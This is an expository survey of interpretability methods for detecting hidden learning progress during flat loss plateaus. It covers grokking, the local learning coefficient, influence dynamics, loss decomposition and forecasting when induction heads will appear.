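The best-known progress measures come from a study of grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They then worked out how the finished network computes the answer. It represents each number as a rotation and combines the rotations, so that the score for each possible answer $c$ to $a+b$ is approximately

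$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $k$ takes only five values, the "key frequencies", and the $\alpha_k$ are constants. For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. For other answers, the cosines partly cancel.

Nanda and colleagues turned this formula into two measures:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the parts of the output that belong to this formula remain. It falls as the circuit forms, even if memorized answers still dominate the full output.
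- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples after removing the key frequencies. A network that has memorized its examples hardly needs these frequencies, so excluded loss stays low until the network starts to rely on the circuit.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
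| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The loss on new pairs therefore dropped thousands of epochs after both measures had changed. It dropped only when weight decay removed the memorized answers, after the circuit had formed.

The measures require the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues knew only from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed circuit and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no threshold for predicting when the loss will drop.

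### Refitting the output layer

A more general test is to freeze a network's inner features, fit new output weights to them, and check whether the predictions improve. This requires the correct answers but no knowledge of the circuit. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, applied the test to two-layer networks whose target depended on a few hidden directions. One target multiplied one input by a smooth function of another. For that target, the loss stayed near 1 for the first 200 updates, while the error after refitting fell from 0.83 to 0.46 on average across 50 random starts. The features' alignment with the hidden directions rose from 0.03 to 0.99 over the same updates.

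Kumar also proved that this happens for a family of targets that includes sums of $z^3-3z$ over several hidden directions. While the loss stays close to its starting value of 1, the error after refitting falls by more than 0.399, and the loss itself falls later. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small initial weights, and it may require extremely wide networks.

Refitting can miss progress if the new output weights use the features badly. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, a simple refit that treated all frequencies equally did worse than the transformer on modular addition. A refit limited to the eight strongest frequencies was ahead of the network in nearly all runs when accuracy on new pairs crossed 50%. The training data alone were enough to choose these eight, so this refit doesn't need the finished network.

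### Attention maps and repeated outputs

Gopalani and Hu looked for signs of progress in a one-layer transformer that reads 16 numbers and adds each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The first output is a copy of the first number. Every batch contained new examples, so the flat curve was the training loss. It is obvious which positions the model should attend to in this task, and their main measure is the share of attention that goes to those positions.

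This share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and it was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss had barely moved. Two other signs can be measured without knowing the right pattern. In the first 50 steps, the network began to repeat the same token, until about 80% of its output tokens matched the next one. Its internal vectors at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Both numbers then began to fall before the loss did.

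To test whether attention caused the delay, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention to the right positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau and kept the average similarity below about 0.6. Factors of 0.2 and 0.5 prolonged both the plateau and the repetition. When they fixed the attention weights and embeddings at their final values from the start, the other layers learned without a significant plateau. Starting with the trained multi-layer perceptron instead didn't help.

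The form of repetition varies by task. When the network had to output running totals, in which neighbouring outputs always differ, it used only a few different tokens but didn't repeat the same one in a row. Similar patterns appear in language models very early in training. Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters reached similarities above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Such a fall shows when a model leaves its first, degenerate state, but not which skill it is about to learn.

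Internal statistics can also lag behind the loss. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) trained a transformer on the Random Hierarchy Model and measured how strongly its activations were correlated at different distances in the sequence. The correlations for each level of the hierarchy appeared one stage after the loss showed that the network had learned that level.

### The local learning coefficient

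The *local learning coefficient* measures how many ways there are to change a network's weights slightly without making its loss worse. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. With two weights and the loss $u^2+v^2$, the low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is only $u^2$, the weight $v$ can change freely and $\lambda=\tfrac12$. A higher coefficient therefore means that the network's function pins down its weights more tightly, which makes it a measure of complexity.

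Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they let the weights wander randomly nearby and measured how much the loss rose on average. They then divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing:

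| Steps | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which tokens often follow each other |
| 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three or more tokens, and the use of positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, with better use of the context |
| After 17,000 | No clear change |

The coefficient thus divided the induction circuit's formation into two stages. While the previous-token heads were forming, the coefficient fell but the loss changed only slightly. Even earlier, between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later form the circuit began to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed.

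The order differs from the one in Reddy's task, where the previous-token head develops last. This is probably because previous-token heads have other uses in ordinary text.

This method doesn't require knowing the circuit, but someone still has to work out what happened in each stage. Hoogland and colleagues don't know why the coefficient fell when the previous-token heads formed, and current theories of stagewise learning mostly predict increases. The coefficient is also strictly defined only at a minimum, and a network near a saddle point isn't at one. The estimates were still stable, and the first four stages appeared in all five training runs. The estimates for the main run took about 200 GPU hours, and Hoogland and colleagues identified the stages only after training, from a smoothed curve.

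### Influence between examples

Instead of asking how much the loss rises when the weights wander, one can ask whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. If they do, training on one example probably helps with the other. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* predicts that this influence can peak when a network switches from one solution to another. If a share $\pi$ of the nearby weight settings use the old solution and the rest use the new one, the switch adds

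$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

to the covariance of the two losses, where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the differences in each example's loss between the solutions. This term is largest when the two solutions have equal shares.

Influence can also change sign. A small linear network in the same study learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds. At first, the example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow", because both are animals, but later it hindered that learning. Briefly removing an example had the largest effect when its measured influence peaked.

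To study induction heads, the researchers trained a language model with 14 million parameters and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. The influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply as the induction heads formed, while the influence between other parts did not. However, the heads' attention had begun to change just before this rise, so measuring influence did not reveal the heads earlier than measuring attention.

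In a public Pythia model, the influence between induction examples in ordinary text began to change at step 128, earlier than the roughly 390 updates that Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives for the first signs of induction heads. But many of these examples are also common phrases, so the early change may have been unrelated to induction.

The measure did help show when extra data would be useful. Giving induction examples more weight late in the plateau sped up learning, but doing so too early delayed the induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming.

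### Splitting the loss

A flat or smoothly falling total loss can also hide skills that are already improving the model's predictions. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for them by splitting the loss in two ways. They follow each example separately, and they attribute each change in its loss to movement along particular directions in the space of weights. To a first approximation, if the weights $\theta$ change by $\Delta\theta$, the loss on example $x$ changes by

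$$\sum_b \big(b\cdot\nabla L(x)\big)\,\big(b\cdot\Delta\theta\big),$$

where each $b$ is one direction. They choose directions in which the loss curves most strongly at some checkpoint and add a correction for this curvature. Then they group examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

On three-digit addition, grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. Splitting the curves by direction also revealed the skill of carrying a digit. The method doesn't need a list of skills, but it does need checkpoints from the whole run and someone to interpret the groups. Because it finds skills through their effect on the loss, it can't detect a component that has started to form but doesn't yet affect any prediction.

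### Forecasting a skill

Finding an early sign in a finished run is easier than predicting when a skill will appear. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when induction would appear. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, varying only the random seed. The models learned to use the repetition after 5,650 to 7,400 steps.

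An alarm went off when a first-layer head paid enough attention to the previous token. On average (median), the skill appeared 975 steps later, and networks with earlier alarms almost always learned it earlier. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well but came only 50 steps ahead, when the improvement was practically under way. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it in new settings:

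| Test | Skill appeared in the predicted window |
|---|---|
| Other networks with the original settings | 15 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| Different learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 |

The revised rule multiplies the time of the alarm by about 1.19 instead of adding a fixed number of steps. The rule had to change because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the time between the alarm and the skill.

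Howe also trained networks that could not learn the skill, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm never went off in these networks. Previous-token heads did not form in the networks trained on data without repetition, which surprised Howe. This is good evidence that a previous-token head can be useless without another head that uses its output.

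In another language, where the previous token directly helped to predict the next one, the alarm went off falsely in all ten networks that could not learn induction. Howe then also required a slight improvement at copying, which eliminated the false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

Public models show the same order, but their checkpoints are too far apart for a precise forecast. In OLMo-2, a previous-token head was present after 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy. Xu dates these heads later in OLMo 1B because of a stricter milestone.

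These methods all depend on knowing the skill and its precursor. No method described here has correctly predicted the arrival of a skill that nobody had specified in advance. In his experiments on grokking, Howe tried a measure that needed no labels and at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. It failed on new runs, where it mostly detected changes he had made to the training. Howe reports that Hennick and Corlouer (2026) found early signs of transitions in four settings but did not give warning times or false-alarm rates.

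*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) found that gradients and weights from early in a run improve predictions of its final accuracy and risk of failure, though sometimes only slightly. These predictions are about how well a network will do on a known task, not which new skills it will learn.

A progress measure can rise in a network that never learns the skill. In one set of Howe's grokking experiments, networks that never generalized showed more apparent progress than successful ones had shown before they improved. Telling the two groups apart requires comparison runs in which the skill cannot form, but developers of the largest models usually have only one full-size run and no such comparisons.
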